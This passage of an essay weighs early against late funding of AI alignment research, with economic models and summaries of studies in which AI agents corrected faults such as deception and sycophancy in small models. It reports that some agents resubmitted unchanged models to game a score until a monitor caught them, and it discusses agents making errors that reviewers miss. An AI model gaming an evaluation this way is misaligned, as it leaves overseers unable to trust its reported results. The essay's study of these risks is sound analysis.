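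A funder who waits will also learn how future systems are designed, whether or not anyone pays for alignment research, as with the price of oil in the synfuels case. But only research can resolve technical uncertainties, such as whether a particular training method works.

Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive. If the funder can then spend a tenth of its money over the last six months, its result improves by 36 per cent. The alarm also raises the best rate of early spending, perhaps because they assume that earlier research makes last-minute research more productive. They expected that doubling the budget alone in those months would produce less than 4 per cent more research, but they were thinking mainly of human researchers, who are scarce.

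### When AI does the research

AI can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small, freely available models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and shared it with the other agents. The score was the percentage of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed, so raising good behaviour from 60 to 90 per cent would score 75 per cent. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers,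 and the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

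The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly luck. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of the reported methods involved cheating.

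Chen and colleagues also used a model to align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what a late funder would need. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on a behavioural audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to correct.

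The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title describes the result better. The agents succeeded on faults that people already knew how to measure. They would have no way to measure progress on a fault that had no test, and they would learn slowly about one that appeared only after days of work.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute think this gap could be disastrous. They argue that developers will eventually have to judge whether a new system is safe to use without known correct answers to check against. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, even without trying to deceive anyone.

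Those mistakes may also be correlated, like the failures of vaccines on one platform. If copies of the same model run three studies and share a blind spot, the three may be little more reliable than one. The prospect of cheap research later is therefore a good reason to postpone work that has reliable tests, but also a reason to pay now for better tests and for ways to check research that people cannot easily judge.

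### A method that lasted and data that aged

The agents relied heavily on older research. In 2023 Wei and colleagues published a way to reduce sycophancy with artificially generated training examples, and three years later 98 per cent of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on it. This may partly reflect habit, because the agents tended to choose the most common approach in the literature. But when Chen and colleagues removed the review of earlier research, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

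Very large collections of human judgements seem to have held their value less well. To train Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta used more than 1.4 million comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Claude Sonnet 5's solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The comparison is rough, because Meta was training for much more than correcting ten faults, and its developers presumably learned things that are still useful. But a funder who had paid for such a collection to correct these faults could now largely replace it with a few thousand examples.

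### Two dates and a fraction lost

A simple example shows how much ageing matters. A funder has $100 million, and the systems it worries about will arrive in five years. It spends x million now and invests the rest, which grows by half. Early findings lose a fraction d of their value before the systems arrive. Research has diminishing returns, so output rises with the square root of spending, and a late budget achieves m times as much as the same budget today. The total useful research is

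(1 − d)√x + m√(1.5 × (100 − x))

and the best share to spend now is

(1 − d)² / ((1 − d)² + 1.5m²)

| Value that early findings lose (d) | Late research half as productive (m = 0.5) | Equally productive (m = 1) | Three times as productive (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 per cent | 40 per cent | 7 per cent |
| A quarter | 60 per cent | 27 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Half | 40 per cent | 14 per cent | 2 per cent |
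| Nine-tenths | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |

The column for m = 0.5 also roughly applies to a funder that sees an even chance of the systems arriving before it can spend what it saved. Such a funder should spend 40 per cent now even if early findings will lose half their value. If AI makes late research three times as productive, the funder should save nearly everything, even if early findings keep all their value.

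But the formula includes only the value of findings. Suppose the findings lose all their value (d = 1), but the first $10 million also trains people and produces tests that make late research more productive. That spending is worthwhile if it raises late output by more than about 5 per cent. This threshold is fairly low, so even a funder who expects AI to do most of the work later has a good reason to pay for some training and tests now.

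Early findings can also protect the systems that developers release in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this benefit in a model of when developers should pause and move computing power to safety research. Delaying the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make research more productive and earlier knowledge would have faded. Even then, the protection lost by waiting may outweigh the gains. In the paper's main comparison, a year-long pause when AI can take over programming lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the condition for waiting is useful even if the percentages are wrong.

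### Measuring a risk and reducing it

Some research measures how serious a danger is, and some reduces it. Miao and Hennessy, in *To Learn or To Change*, study how to divide money between the two, using climate change as their example. In their model, nobody knows at first whether the problem is real. If it is, it causes damage every year until researchers find a fix. Spending on measurement helps people learn sooner whether the problem is real, and spending on a fix helps researchers find one sooner.

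It is almost never right to fund measurement of a problem and the search for a fix at the same time if the measurement does nothing to help find the fix. A funder who is unsure whether the problem is real should measure first and then decide, while one who is fairly confident that it is real should go straight to funding the fix. Funding both at once can be worthwhile when a successful measurement also makes a breakthrough more likely, as when research into the cause of ozone depletion showed which chemicals to phase out.

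The next table applies their formulas to a problem that would cause damage of 1 a year, with future costs discounted at 5 per cent. Raising the yearly chance of a fix by one percentage point costs 1, and raising the yearly chance of learning the truth by the same amount costs 0.38. Learning the truth adds about four percentage points to the yearly chance of a fix.

| Chance that the problem is real | Best plan at the start |
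|---|---|
| Below 21 per cent | Fund neither |
| 21 to 31 per cent | Measure only |
| 31 to 43 per cent | Fund both |
| 43 to 89 per cent | Work on the fix only |
| Above 89 per cent | Fund both |

Above 89 per cent, the funder hardly needs to learn whether the problem is real, and pays for measurement because it helps researchers find a fix. Without that help, measurement would never be worth funding at this price. When measurement and the fix are both worth funding, they are substitutes, so the funder should spend less on the fix if measurement becomes cheaper.

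Measurement probably helps alignment research a lot, because a good test of deception gives people and AI agents something to improve against. Even a funder already convinced of the danger therefore has a reason to pay for it. The climate model also assumes that everybody can recognise a fix once it exists. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an alignment method could look successful and still fail, which would make measurement more valuable than it appears in the table.

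### Companies in a race

Whether alignment research is best done now or later, companies may fund too little of it, because rivals can often use the findings without paying, as with the first synfuel plant. Companies have more reason to fund fixes to their own products, because customers will pay for the improvement. Alignment research also uses scarce computing power, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts the services that customers lose when the research delays a new model.

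A race can make this worse. Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, but Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a race for AGI removes the value of waiting. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers damage D. The loser of the race gets a share S of the value. The two players then receive

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

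Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same for both, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to lead or follow. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. The leader can expect −130 and the follower −200, so each player prefers to lead, although both would be better off at zero if nobody deployed the system. Deployment is worthwhile for the leader only if V is above 262.5, but the players will race whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

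This result assumes that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose there is a chance w that the rival also holds back, in which case both get zero. Holding back is then worth −200 × (1 − w), which beats −130 if w is above 35 per cent. If the damage is ten times larger, w only has to be above 3.5 per cent. A larger potential disaster can therefore deter players who trust each other even a little, contrary to Tan's conclusion that it will not deter anyone. This makes an agreement that each side can verify more useful than his model implies.

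The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. If freely available models soon catch up with the best ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, the loser keeps a good part of the value. If the loser gets 40 per cent, the players race only when V is above 62.5, and if they split the value equally, they have no reason to race.

The players in Tan's model are the United States and China, but companies face other pressures, such as customers and lawsuits. OpenAI has shelved one model after its own safety tests. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cites laboratories that closed their safety teams as evidence of racing. OpenAI disbanded such a team in 2024, but Chen and colleagues did their research as part of a programme run by Anthropic, so not every company in the race has stopped paying for this work.

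One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader privately liable for a disaster. His formula for the necessary liability comes to zero when the winner takes everything, which appears to be an algebraic slip. His own thresholds imply that the liability would have to equal the whole damage, which is 1,000 in the example. No company could pay that after a global catastrophe, so the leader would have to put up money or buy insurance beforehand, probably for much less than the full amount.

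The model also assumes that safety improves only with time. The chance that the system is safe after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−kτ), where k is the speed of learning. If k is 0.1, the chance after five years is 39 per cent. If more funding could double k, the chance after the same five years would be 63 per cent. A race that makes waiting impossible would then strengthen the case for paying early, because nobody could count on extra time for research later.

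### Research that does harm or never ends

Alignment research can also make a disaster more likely. A system that follows instructions better is a better product, so a company may release it sooner. Suppose an unproven system has a 50 per cent chance of release and, if released, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 5 per cent. If research lowers the danger after release to 8 per cent but raises the chance of release to 70 per cent, the total risk rises to 5.6 per cent. The research would have reduced the risk only if the chance of release had stayed below 62.5 per cent.

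This objection applies most to work that makes current products more reliable. Companies would probably do much of that work anyway, so a donor who pays for it adds little benefit or harm. The objection applies less to tests that can reveal a reason not to release a system. Cook and Corlouer leave the problem out of their calculations, but acknowledge that heavy spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up its development.

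The Clinch River reactor suggests that a research programme is harder to stop than to start, although supporters of doubtful research sometimes argue the opposite as a reason to keep funding it. Alignment research is also hard to stop, because researchers' jobs depend on the programme and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is working. As with the government's pilot, a trial that is worth running if the funder will stop after a failure may not be worth running if the funder will continue anyway.

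Fixed-term grants would help, especially if renewal depends on a result that outsiders can check, such as beating existing methods on a hidden test. AI agents are easier to stop than a research institute, because a funder can rent them by the hour and nobody's career depends on the next run. But where no good test exists, the funder will need experts to judge whether to continue, and many of them will work in the field.
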